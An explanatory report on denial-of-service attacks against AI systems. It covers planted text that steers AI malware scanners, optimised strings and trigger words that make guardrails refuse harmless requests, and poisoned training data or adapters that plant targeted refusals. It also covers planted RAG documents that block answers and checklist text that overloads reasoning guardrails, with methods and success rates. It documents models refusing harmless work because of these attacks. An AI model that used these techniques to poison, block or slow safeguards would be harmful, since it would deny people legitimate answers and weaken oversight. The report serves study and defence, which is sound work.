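In a Talos study, Fetterman examined 84 samples, collected from January 2025 through July 2026, from four malware families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Talos tracks them with CAIRN, a toolkit for finding and classifying malware that uses AI (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). In tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

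That figure covers only the most successful techniques, so the overall average would be lower. It also applies to what Talos defines as malware containing natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis, a category that includes FRUITSHELL's false assurance about prime numbers. The 35% therefore measures how well planted language can steer an analysis, not how likely a weapons request is to make a scanner refuse. In JFrog's results, some setups always blocked and others never did, which suggests that a single average for refusals would mean little.

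The 84 samples also don't show what share of all malware contains this kind of language, because Talos deliberately searches for files that have it.

If planted text defeats any one scanner 35% of the time, an organisation with a single scanner faces that full risk. If five independent scanners examine the same public package, the chance that the text defeats all five is 0.35 to the fifth power, or about 0.5%. One scanner that succeeds can lead to a public warning, which is roughly how defenders learned about Hades. But scanners built on the same model behind the same guardrail are not independent, and may all fail together.

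### How serious is the threat?

There is little evidence so far that the planted text has caused damage. Socket, JFrog and ESET don't name any scanner that let malware through because of it. The attacks they describe were real, and Hades stole credentials by design, but the planted text may have contributed nothing. Victims rarely publish how their defences failed, so the lack of a named scanner is only weak evidence that none failed this way.

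Older detection methods also still work, because a conventional scanner has no refusals to trigger. Socket calls the planted comment "not a magical bypass" and lists methods it doesn't affect, including searches for known patterns, measurements of how scrambled the data is, and rules about what a program does when it runs. JFrog gives two examples from its own sample. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything, yet it started a program on installation and executed a large scrambled block of text as code. An ordinary rule can catch either behavior without a model. The attack mainly threatens teams that let a model decide alone or use its verdict to choose which files to check further.

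Planted text can also give the attacker away. JFrog recommends treating any attempt to manipulate the analyser as a warning sign, whatever the analyser concludes, and Talos searches for such language to find new samples. Fetterman argues that the text is always detectable because it must be in plain view for a model to read it. The fingerprinting script weakens that argument slightly, because its prompt was written in invisible characters and a search for dangerous words would have missed it. But a long run of invisible characters in a program is also suspicious, and veritas needed only a few lines of code to decode this one.

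However, the text is good but not conclusive evidence of malice. It shows that somebody didn't want a model to read the file. That person may be a thief, a company guarding its code, or a blogger like Aphyr, who put Anthropic's string on his own pages. A search for the text would also flag a security article that quotes the malware. The sensible response is to examine such a file more closely.

The threat could still grow even if the trick becomes no more reliable. Adding a comment takes almost no effort, and a short delay can help a worm because one stolen publishing key is enough to infect more packages. Analysts who depend on a model to read obfuscated code would be affected first, as veritas was. Defenders can't simply block every file that a model refuses to read, because an attacker could then get a harmless program blocked by planting a comment in it.

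## How can a harmless request be made to look forbidden?

The malware authors planted text that almost any safety-trained model would class as forbidden. An attacker who wants to block someone's ordinary requests can use much less, sometimes one word or a few meaningless syllables. A safeguard computes its result from the text, without access to the person's intent, so the attacker only has to change that result.

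### A score and a threshold

Classifier guardrails such as Llama Guard block a text if its score reaches a threshold. Llama Guard is a language model whose answer begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe". A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

Suppose a guardrail blocks any request with a harm score above 0.5, and a maths question scores 0.02. An attacker who can add to the question looks for text that raises the combined score above 0.5. The question is still harmless, and the added text needn't ask for anything harmful either. It only needs features that the guardrail learned to associate with harm.

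Zhang, Xiong and Mao automated the search for such additions. In their main scenario the attacker hides the addition in a victim's prompt template, so one string has to work with requests that the attacker has never seen. The search program starts from an openly harmful sentence, which already triggers the guardrail, and alters it step by step. At each step it swaps or deletes tokens (the word fragments that models read), tries the results on a dozen harmless requests, and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss:

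loss(*a*) = average improbability of "unsafe" + *w*₁ · length(*a*)² + *w*₂ · similarity(*a*)

The improbability term falls as the guardrail becomes more likely to answer "unsafe" to the sample requests. The length term favours short strings, the similarity term penalises resemblance to the original harmful sentence, and the two weights *w* set how much these two terms count. An attacker who has the guardrail's parameters can also calculate which swaps are likely to help. After about fifty rounds, the sentence has become a fragment that contains no request, but the guardrail still answers "unsafe".

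Adding about 30 characters, with no special symbols, to the end of harmless requests made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of them, including general questions, programming tasks, maths and logic puzzles. Banning a list of toxic words hardly helped, because the attack program found strings of about 49 characters that worked equally well. The attack was weaker on long requests and when the string was placed at a random point in the text. With random placement, the success rate rose from 53.5% on the original Llama Guard to 79.6% on the second version and 83.5% on the third.

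The strings look only somewhat harmless, because many still contain pieces of alarming words and anyone who opened the template would see gibberish.

The April 2025 version of the paper adds attackers who can't see the parameters. They can search for a string using only queries, or copy one that worked on Llama Guard 3 and hope it works on other models. The table gives the share of harmless requests blocked when the string came at the end.

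| Target | Search using the parameters | Search by queries | String copied from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | not reported | 27.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | not reported | 65.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% | – |
| Vicuna | 99.9% | not reported | 54.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | parameters not public | 52.7% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | parameters not public | 15.5% | 0.7% |

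Gemini resisted about as well as GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that meaningless text disturbs models less if they reason step by step, but they didn't test this. The table compares two kinds of safeguard, since the GPT models and Vicuna refuse because of their own safety training, while Llama Guard is a separate filter. All of these models are now old, so the figures are better evidence that the search works than of how current products would perform.

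The two defences in the study did more harm than good. One randomly perturbs the incoming text to try to break the attack string, and the other adds a counter-prompt optimised to resist attacks. Both lowered the attack's success rate, but with either in place the guardrail caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests, and it wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones when nobody was attacking.

The attack's weak point is the access it requires. Zhang and colleagues mention AnythingLLM, a program for building applications on language models. A public database listed 46 vulnerabilities in it, most involving unauthorised access to files. But an attacker who can rewrite files on someone's computer can usually do worse than block their chatbot. Zhang and colleagues answer that this attack is stealthier than shutting the software down, and a user who sees only refusals may well blame the provider.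 Doctored templates are easier to spread, because people copy templates from articles online. An attacker may not need the template at all if an agent adds outside files to its model's input, or if a RAG system adds documents it retrieves. The victim can end the attack by finding the string and deleting it.

### The refusal direction

A safety-trained model refuses without a separate filter, but researchers have found something inside it that behaves rather like a score. At each of its layers, the model represents each token of the text it processes as a long list of numbers called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to the numbers.

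Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 openly available chat models. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after each instruction, and took the difference between the two averages:

*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The researchers calculated *r* at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the version that controlled refusal best. Erasing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it to the activations, so that *x* became *x* + *r*, made them refuse harmless ones. With *r* added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

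An outsider can't add numbers to a model's activations directly, but every word in a prompt changes them. A word that moves them far enough along this direction should have a similar effect.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported that refusal depends on cones of directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions too incomplete to answer. The directions were clearly different, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction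 mainly changed how the model worded its refusal. An attacker who only wants a refusal therefore probably doesn't need to evoke a particular kind.

In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), adding the direction at its natural strength made Qwen and Llama models refuse harmless prompts but had no effect on Mistral or Gemma. Joad and colleagues did get a Gemma model to refuse, but at a strength they had selected for producing refusals, so the difference in strength may explain part of the disagreement.

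Refusing a request and judging it harmful seem to be separate processes in a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a direction that tracks harmfulness, distinct from the refusal direction. To tell the two apart, the researchers added a question to harmless instructions asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though that push makes a model refuse in ordinary use.

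A reader of the researchers' summary objected that answering "No" is not refusing, and asked whether the direction really controls refusal. The researchers replied that it may simply bring out the words models usually use to refuse. That weakens the test a little, because a push towards negative-sounding words would also keep the answer at "No". Still, clustering the activations gave the same result, with some refused requests falling among those the model represented as harmless. Defenders might therefore be able to compare a refusal with the model's internal estimate of harm and review any mismatch. This check wouldn't catch an addition that also raises the estimate of harm.

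### Words that raise refusals

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, used a direction of this kind to measure individual words. They combined 96 prompts with 24 word pairs, appending either a word associated with harm or a neutral word of similar length. Subtracting the neutral version from the harmful one removes the effect of the prompt itself and of having an extra word at the end. The remaining difference pointed in much the same direction for 21 of the 24 harm words.

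They then measured how far each of 71,583 words moved the activations of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, along that direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes moved them furthest. Words about weapons and hacking also ranked high, but below the sexual terms and slurs, so a defender who searched templates only for weapons vocabulary would miss some of the strongest triggers.

The ten words that had moved the model's activations furthest on harmless prompts also made it refuse more often. When the researchers appended them to 20 harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, refusals rose by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the stray word as part of the request. In an earlier test with harmful prompts, the inserted word raised refusals even in cases where the model, asked in a separate chat, identified it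 as the word that didn't belong.

The study's largest figure, a rise of up to 49 points from a single word, comes from harmful prompts that the models had previously answered. The models were presumably closer to refusing those prompts than they would be to refusing a question about yoga. The result for harmless prompts is more relevant to denial of service, but it comes from one model and 20 prompts.

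Legitimate users who try to reassure a model may still be refused. The researchers guessed that words suggesting authorisation, defence, education or fiction would reduce refusals, but none of them did, and words about containment increased refusals. This fits the finding in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that models refused network defenders more often when the defenders said they had permission. Replacing one word in a refused but harmless prompt with a harmless synonym worked better, cutting refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models.

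Unlike the search by Zhang, Xiong and Mao, this attack needs no optimised gibberish. An ordinary word may be enough, and it would look less strange in a document. But the ranking differs between models. The other seven models' lists agreed with that of Qwen3.5-4B at rank correlations between 0.36 and 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order, so an attacker would do best with a list made for the target or a closely related model. The study tested eight open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and none of the leading commercial models.

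### Cues that defences learn

A stray word can matter so much because, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* argued, training ties refusal to harmless wording that harmful examples happen to contain. Defences against prompt injection can learn such superficial features too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, write the condition as

*I*(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent(*x*); *z*)

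Here *z* is the label "benign" or "attack", φ(*x*) is a surface feature of the text such as a keyword or its position, and *I* measures how much one variable reveals about another. When the feature predicts the label much better than the intent does, a model can score well in training while ignoring intent.

They tested StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that retrain a model to resist prompt injection, on Llama 3 and Mistral models. Injected instructions often come late in a prompt. To see whether the defences had learned to distrust that position, the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. The results for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, were:

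| Model | Question in first place refused | Question in second place refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no added defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no added defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defences were arguably working partly as intended, since many prompt injections add an unrelated task after the main one, and a cautious model might reasonably ignore it. The false refusals in the keyword test are harder to justify. Adding one word common in attack examples to a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%, while unrelated technical words of similar length had no such effect.

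Li and colleagues studied accidental errors, but an attacker could exploit both tendencies. Someone who can add text to a prompt could insert one of the suspicious words, or make the user's request come second by putting a harmless task before it. A content filter would find nothing to flag in either addition. Whether this works in practice would depend on the defence and on how the application separates instructions from data.

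### Refusals planted in training

The attacker can also supply the training examples. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried the simplest form of this with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a finished model further on new examples. Ten harmless questions paired with refusals made GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of harmless requests. Twenty examples that tied refusal to a harmless sentence made it refuse 77.8% of requests containing that sentence. The same attacks made GPT-4o refuse only 2.3% and 12.5% of such requests, respectively.

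*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) describes an attack that makes a model refuse one topic or group and behave normally otherwise. A model that refused nearly everything wouldn't stay in use for long. The attacker trains a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra parameters that customises a model, and shares it publicly on a site such as Hugging Face. In the main experiment, 8,500 of the 10,000 training examples were ordinary instructions with good answers, 300 were normal safety training, and 1,200 were poisoned.

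The attacker poisons the training data by pairing harmless questions about the target group, such as men, with polite refusals, and the same questions about another group, such as women, with helpful answers. Because the questions differ only in the group they mention, the model can only learn to refuse based on the group.

The researchers targeted men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. With the full 12% of poisoned data, four models refused between 87.75% and 90.5% of harmless requests about the targets, but only about 2% of requests on other subjects. Their helpfulness and safety scores stayed normal. With 2% poisoned data, Llama 2 still refused 68% of requests about the targets. Narrower targets required less poisoned data. When the target was only the Democratic Party's healthcare policy, two models refused 73% and 76% of questions about it with 0.2% poisoned data.

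These percentages are shares of the small fine-tuning dataset, not the enormous one used to train the original model. Al Mamun and colleagues acknowledge that 2% is not small compared with the share of genuine safety examples, which is usually about 3% of fine-tuning data.

The refusals carried over into applications built on the poisoned models. ChatDoctor, a medical chatbot, asks patients for their ethnicity because it can affect medical advice. After 1% poisoning, it refused 23% of questions from patients who said they were South Asian, but very few of the same questions from other patients. In a system for screening job applicants, a model first summarised each CV and then judged the summary. The attackers had trained it to refuse to summarise CVs from Stanford graduates. A refusal contains no qualifications, so the candidate scored badly, and people using the system would see a weak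 candidate without seeing the refusal. With 1% poisoning, the system rejected 27% of suitable Stanford graduates, but only 2% when the researchers changed the name of the university on the same CVs.

Further training weakened the effect without removing it. After 150 passes through 1,000 unrelated examples about cricket, the model still refused 19% to 27% of requests about the targets. The attack also works in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model on their own data and send only the parameter changes to a central server. One malicious participant in ten produced a refusal rate of about 59%, or 66% if that participant also altered its training objective.

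Existing defences mostly missed the poisoning. A scanner for malicious adapters flagged none of the ten poisoned adapters it was tested on, though it caught adapters poisoned in other ways. Discarding the half of the training examples that were hardest for the model to learn removed 48% of the poisoned ones, no better than discarding half at random. A detector based on activations was almost perfect against other poisoning attacks but at most 13% accurate against this one. That test was demanding, because the detector was trained on refusals about men and tested on refusals about the Democratic Party.

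According to Al Mamun and colleagues, these failures happen because a safety-trained model has already learned to refuse. The attacker only extends that habit to a new subject, which changes the model less than teaching it a new behaviour. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found planted refusals harder to suppress than other planted behaviour and gives a similar explanation. Planted refusals probably share mechanisms with legitimate ones, so suppressing one risks damaging the other.

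The victim still has to choose the attacker's adapter or data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that developers have a reason to choose, because it improves a model's score on a public benchmark. One of the paper's tests used FalseReject, which measures how well models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Without altering the benchmark, the researchers poisoned 2% of a training set so that models would refuse questions about preventing self-harm or reducing the danger of an overdose.

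A small Qwen model trained on this data improved its FalseReject score from 53 to 90, and a small Gemma model improved from 50 to 87. Yet they refused 92% and nearly 100% of new questions about the two targeted subjects. A developer comparing scores would conclude that the training had fixed the model's needless refusals, but the model would refuse to tell people how to keep someone alive after an overdose.

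Paraphrasing the data with a language model didn't stop a related version of the attack, in which a developer builds training examples from a poisoned benchmark, because a paraphrased question about overdoses is still about overdoses. Filters that look for odd or hard-to-learn examples also failed, since the poisoned examples were more fluent and easier to learn than the clean ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering out unusually fluent or easy-to-learn examples might work instead. They ran each experiment once, on models with three or four billion parameters, and didn't test whether developers would adopt such data. When they switched to training on preferences between pairs of answers, the planted behaviour appeared at most 30% of the time.

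Guardrails are open to the same kind of poisoning, possibly by an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied Rapid Response, which they report Anthropic uses among its safeguards. When a new jailbreak gets past the guardrail, a language model writes variations on it, and the developer retrains the guardrail on them. The attacker submits a working jailbreak that contains a hidden instruction. This instruction makes the language model write harmless requests of the attacker's choosing instead, and these enter the training data labelled as jailbreaks.

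Eighteen such submissions were enough to poison 1% of the training data. After retraining on that data, Llama Guard 4 blocked every multiple-choice question if the attacker had targeted that format, and 98% of professional law questions if the attacker had targeted that subject. Across five targeted subjects, it blocked an average of 77.8% of harmless questions, compared with 4.7% in other subjects. An attacker could also target a company. In one test, the guardrail blocked 98% of harmless queries that mentioned ChatGPT but only 19% of those that mentioned Claude.

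The researchers used Gemini to write the variations because GPT and Claude refused the task, and a company's own process may differ. The attack also works only if the model follows the hidden instruction. When the researchers replaced Gemini with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, false positives on law questions fell from 98% to zero. Huang and colleagues expect attackers to do better if they adapt their instructions, which were fixed in this test. Screening the submissions with another model was less effective, missing 10.3% of the poisoned ones. At that rate, an attacker would need to send about 175 poisoned submissions to get 18 through.

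## How can one planted document stop an AI system from answering?

A blocking attack on a RAG system works faster than poisoned training data, which has no effect until a developer trains a model on it. The system reads documents when someone asks a question, so one suitable document on Wikipedia, in a forum or among customer reviews can make it refuse a question that it answered the day before.

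### From a question to a refusal

Suppose that someone asks a RAG system which tea brands are safe, one of the example questions in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*. The system answers in four steps:

1. An embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done this for every document in the collection.
2. A retriever compares these lists and selects the documents closest to the question, often five of them.
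3. The software puts the question and the selected documents into a prompt. The prompt usually tells the model to answer from the documents, and to reply "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer.
4. The model writes a reply.

A blocking document must be close enough to the question for the retriever to select it. It must then make the model refuse, even though the other four documents may contain a perfectly good answer. In slightly simplified notation, the paper's condition for success is

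*d* ∈ *R*(*q*, *K*′; *k*) and *G*(*q*, *D*) ∈ *Y*

where ∈ means "is one of". Here *q* is the question, *d* is the planted document, and *K*′ is the collection after the attacker has added *d* to it. The retriever *R* selects *k* documents from *K*′, and *D* is the set it selects. *G* is the model, which writes a reply from the question and those documents, and *Y* is the set of all replies that count as refusals.

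Getting the planted document retrieved is the easier half of the attack. Retrievers look for text that resembles the question, so an attacker can copy the question into the document. When Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) did this in *Machine Against the RAG*, the retriever selected over 97% of their documents for the intended question and none of them for any other question in the test. An operator would therefore see only the targeted question fail.

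### Suffixes and instructions

Shafran and colleagues called their attack "jamming". The planted document contains a copy of the question followed by a suffix of 50 tokens, which a program finds by trial and error. In each round, the program tries 32 replacement tokens at one position in the suffix. It asks the target system the question after each replacement and keeps the version whose reply is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know which models the system uses, but must query it thousands of times while repeatedly editing the document.

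On six open models with up to 13 billion parameters, Jamming blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions the models had answered before. The suffixes seldom worked on models they weren't made for, blocking at most 19% of questions on the other small models and at most 13% on larger ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They are also gibberish, so a filter can recognise them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The blocking documents had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for genuine ones.

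Of three models that Shafran and colleagues compared on a public safety benchmark, Llama 2 7B had the best overall score and was also the easiest to jam. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the attack exploits a model's tendency to decline, so models that decline more readily should be easier to jam.

In the same study, a plain instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse blocked up to 90% of questions without any search. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant called MutedRAG, which tells the model to drop the original question and respond to an explicitly forbidden request instead. With GPT-4, it blocked 79.3% of questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several documents, but only about a quarter of questions from two other sets. If the attacker knows which retriever the target uses, one document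 can also cover several similar questions. In one configuration, 785 documents reached the top five results for 3,724 questions.

Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, disguised an instruction to refuse as a safety warning. In their attack, white denial of service (WDoS), a planted document falsely claims that the other documents are badly distorted and tells the model not to answer for safety's sake. They reasoned that filters would be less likely to remove a warning that looked well-meant, and that models would be more likely to obey it. They built the attack for a benchmark of 100 questions about Chinese news.

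### TabooRAG

A filter can look for the gibberish in a Jamming document or the instruction in a MutedRAG or WDoS document. The documents used in TabooRAG, the attack in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, contain neither. They link the subject of the question to an invented legal or safety risk, which is meant to make the model refuse without being told to.

For the question about tea, the attacker invents a contamination investigation. The planted document describes any list of safe brands as a hazard, because it might falsely reassure people or help a poisoner avoid detection. If the investigation were real, declining to name brands would be defensible. The model's mistake is trusting the document, and a model with better judgement about risk could make the same mistake.

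Most of the test questions were less risky than this one. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to classify all 600, and it rated 508 as far from any risk.

The attacker builds a stand-in for the target system from models they can use freely, and never contacts the target itself. They have a language model draft a document, then check whether the stand-in retrieves it and refuses to answer the question. If the document fails, they return it to the language model for another attempt. They save successful approaches in a library for use on similar questions. The attack took an average of nine model calls per question, compared with 3,913 for Jamming. Without the library, its success rate against GPT-5.2 on one question set fell from 76.3% to 46.3%.

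### Before and after filtering

The researchers tested nine models, from the small Llama-3-8B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2. They took 200 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions (which draws on Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (which draws on web pages), and planted one document per question. The results count only questions a model had answered without the attack. In a second set of results, Prompt-Guard, Meta's classifier for detecting prompt injection, screened each new document before it could enter the collection.

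TabooRAG blocked an average of 66.2% of questions without the filter and 62.1% with it, across all 27 combinations of model and question set. The table shows the share of Natural Questions blocked on the smallest model and on one of the most capable.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, no filter | Llama-3-8B, filtered | GPT-5.2, no filter | GPT-5.2, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 63.7% | 5.8% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
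| MutedRAG | 74.8% | 12.2% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| WDoS | 40.8% | 6.8% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 61.6% | 60.5% | 76.3% | 73.1% |

MutedRAG's instructions mostly fail on newer models. The attack blocked 79.3% of HotpotQA questions with GPT-4 but only 4.6% with GPT-5.2. WDoS, which uses false warnings, remains more effective. Without a filter, it beat TabooRAG on HotpotQA for eight of the nine models and blocked up to 99.0% of questions, but with the filter it never blocked more than 7.2%. Screening uploads for instructions is therefore well worth doing, even though it hardly affects TabooRAG.

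When the TabooRAG attack failed against GPT-5.2, it was mostly because the retriever hadn't selected the planted document. On Natural Questions, the retriever selected 82.4% of the planted documents and the attack blocked 76.3% of the questions, so GPT-5.2 refused more than nine times in ten when the planted document was retrieved. The attack still blocked 77.8% of questions when the researchers added every document known to contain the answer alongside the planted one.

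These figures count "I don't know" as a refusal, which could overstate the attack's success because a confused model could give the same reply. To check, the researchers reran 212 of these cases without the line in the prompt that suggests those words. The model refused explicitly in 206 of them.

### Do refusal criteria carry over between models?

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* attributes TabooRAG's ability to work across different models to "alignment homogeneity". Developers train their models to refuse much the same categories of request, including those that involve physical harm, social bias or legal trouble. An invented risk that makes one model refuse should therefore make others refuse too, including models the attacker has never tried.

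To test whether the documents work across models, the researchers built a set against each of nine models and tried every set on all nine, using Natural Questions. Documents built against Llama-3-8B, which anyone can download, blocked 83.3% of questions on GPT-5.2. The lowest rate in the comparison was 42.3%. Jamming's suffixes had barely transferred between models, so TabooRAG's documents exploit something more general.

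The same table shows large differences between models. Documents built against GPT-5.2 blocked 90.7% of questions on GPT-5.2 but 53.4% to 68.0% on the other models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro resisted better than the older DeepSeek-V3.2 in all nine comparisons, so susceptibility can differ even between models from the same developer.

Shared criteria also can't easily explain why documents built against Llama-3-8B blocked Gemma-3-12B more often (70.1%) than documents built against Gemma itself (54.0%). Perhaps Llama was harder to block, so the documents that succeeded against it were more convincing.

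A statistical analysis of 330 questions whose planted documents reached the models found that the models tended to refuse the same ones. After the researchers adjusted for each model's average, a single shared pattern accounted for 36.6% of the variation in the results, leaving most of it outside the pattern. Chance alone would rarely produce more than about 15%. The pattern may partly reflect how believable each document was, which would affect every model even if their refusal criteria differed. The researchers ruled out simple overlaps in wording as an explanation but didn't test for believability.

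The models' internal activations offer some support for the paper's explanation. In five open models, TabooRAG's documents consistently pushed the activations towards refusal, while the earlier attacks did so mainly in Llama-3-8B. Overall, the evidence supports a substantial overlap in what makes models refuse, but "homogeneity" is too strong a word. An attacker doesn't need homogeneity, since even in the worst pairing, the attack blocked two questions in five.

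### Defences

The researchers tried six defences against TabooRAG with GPT-5.2 as the target. The table gives the share of questions still blocked.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Reword the question before searching | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Remove retrieved documents that look like prompt injection | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
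| Remove retrieved documents that seem irrelevant | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Have a second model check whether the documents justify the refusal | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
| Reject implausible uploads | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Reject uploads that resemble fake news | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

The second model fails because it reads the same planted document, which appears to justify a refusal. The plausibility check is based on how a document reads, so it can't establish whether the investigation took place. Filters on retrieved documents sometimes made matters worse, probably by removing genuine documents and leaving the planted one. Measuring perplexity didn't help either, because TabooRAG's documents are ordinary prose.

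Some measures that weaken Jamming don't weaken TabooRAG. When a system using Vicuna 7B retrieved ten documents instead of three, Jamming's success rate fell from 72% to 26%, presumably because the genuine documents diluted the suffix. TabooRAG generally did better with more retrieved documents, since the planted one was more likely to be among them.

Two methods that retrain a model to resist prompt injection had mixed effects on Jamming. SecAlign cut the attack's success rate to 20% or less, while StruQ increased it in eight of nine tests. Each test had only 20 questions.

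*DenialRAG* (2026) evaluates other, more general defences against planted documents. One of them, RobustRAG, divides the retrieved documents into groups, has the model answer from each group, and takes a vote. A single planted document could then spoil only one group's answer. This might work against TabooRAG when several documents contain the answer. If only one does, the other groups lack the information needed to produce a useful answer for the vote. *DenialRAG* points out that all the defences it evaluates act after the poisoned document has entered the collection.

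An operator who also watches for sudden refusals could still miss an attack that makes the model give empty answers instead. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted documents that allege conflicts between sources, so that the model would discuss the subject fluently without committing to an answer. On three older open models, this produced empty answers to at least 79% of questions. On two of the three question sets, fewer than 2% of the replies were outright refusals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the threat may be smaller where operators control uploads and verify where documents come from.

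### Who could gain?

Shafran and colleagues suggest several people with a motive to block answers: a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries, someone with a criminal record, and an employee whose customers have complained. A manufacturer might also try to block questions about a fault in its product. Such people may prefer a refusal to a false answer because a refusal makes no claim that anyone can check against the facts. Models also refuse often enough that one more refusal doesn't look strange.

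The manufacturer would face practical difficulties, though. Customers describe the same fault in many ways, and the attacker has to anticipate them. Rewording the question cut Jamming's success to 16% or less, although it reduced TabooRAG's success much less on two of its three question sets. The refusal might also mention the invented safety investigation, which a company hiding a fault would hardly want its customers to read about. The document stays in the collection, where the operator can find it and perhaps trace who added it.

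The evidence for these attacks comes from experiments. The TabooRAG researchers built their own systems from public question sets and planted nothing in public collections or live services. The closest real event described so far is the halting of TomWikiAssist, but that agent fetched the Wikipedia talk page on a schedule instead of finding it through a search. A real blocking attack could easily go unnoticed because, as Liang and colleagues observe, people readily mistake its effects for the ordinary limitations of a RAG system.

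## How can a guardrail or its human reviewers be overloaded?

An attacker can stop a system by giving its safeguard so much to consider that the check takes far too long. Unlike a blocking document, this doesn't require the model to refuse. It works against reasoning guardrails, which write out an analysis before giving a verdict, and against people who review alarms or approve an agent's actions.

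### The agent waits for the guardrail

A reasoning guardrail reads whatever the agent has fetched before it approves each action, and the agent has to wait. The wait depends mostly on how much the guardrail writes. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) measured 0.664 seconds per check for a guardrail that argues both sides before deciding, and 0.067 seconds for one that answers directly. These small delays add up over a programming task, which may take an agent 15 to 30 actions, with a check before each. Some guardrails are much slower. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, one called RoboSafe made an agent take 20.4 times as long to do harmless tasks, even without an attack.

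An attacker who lengthens the guardrail's analysis delays every step at which the guardrail reads the planted text. If the text stays in the task record, it can delay every remaining step.

### Text that resembles a checklist

Reasoning guardrails usually follow a template in which they list the categories of risk, assess each one, weigh the evidence and give a verdict. Zhou and colleagues found that if a fetched page contains text laid out like further steps of this template, the guardrail tends to work through them as part of its own task. The text contains requests for more safety analysis but none for anything harmful. In one case, about 800 planted characters led the guardrail to write an analysis of more than 50,000 characters.

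Measurements inside the guardrail suggest that little of this extra text is useful. When the guardrail was stuck in such a loop, its attention to the headings in its own output was 9.6 times the normal level, and its uncertainty about the next token fell by half. The researchers conclude that it was filling in a template it had generated.

The researchers developed the texts on TS-Guard-8B, an open guardrail whose full analysis they could read. A language model proposed variations, and they kept those that produced the longest analyses. They then tested the texts on eight models, using three collections of agent tasks. The paper's introduction mentions eight models besides TS-Guard, but its results list seven. The analyses were 13 to 63 times as long as those for harmless text of the same size. On the three commercial models, which the researchers could not inspect, the increase was 16 to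 28 times. Two of those models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024.

Six earlier methods for making language models do unnecessary work increased the work done by Claude 3.5 Haiku to at most 1.2 times its normal level. Many of them plant a difficult puzzle or a string of odd tokens. A guardrail inspects the puzzle as part of the page instead of trying to solve it, as a chatbot might. The checklist works because it keeps the guardrail on its assigned task.

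### Tests in four agent systems

Zhou and colleagues also attacked four complete agent systems. The paper's introduction lists the largest increases (36.3, 148, 131 and 18 times) as delays, but the first and last are increases in tokens.

| System | The agent's work | Largest increase | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
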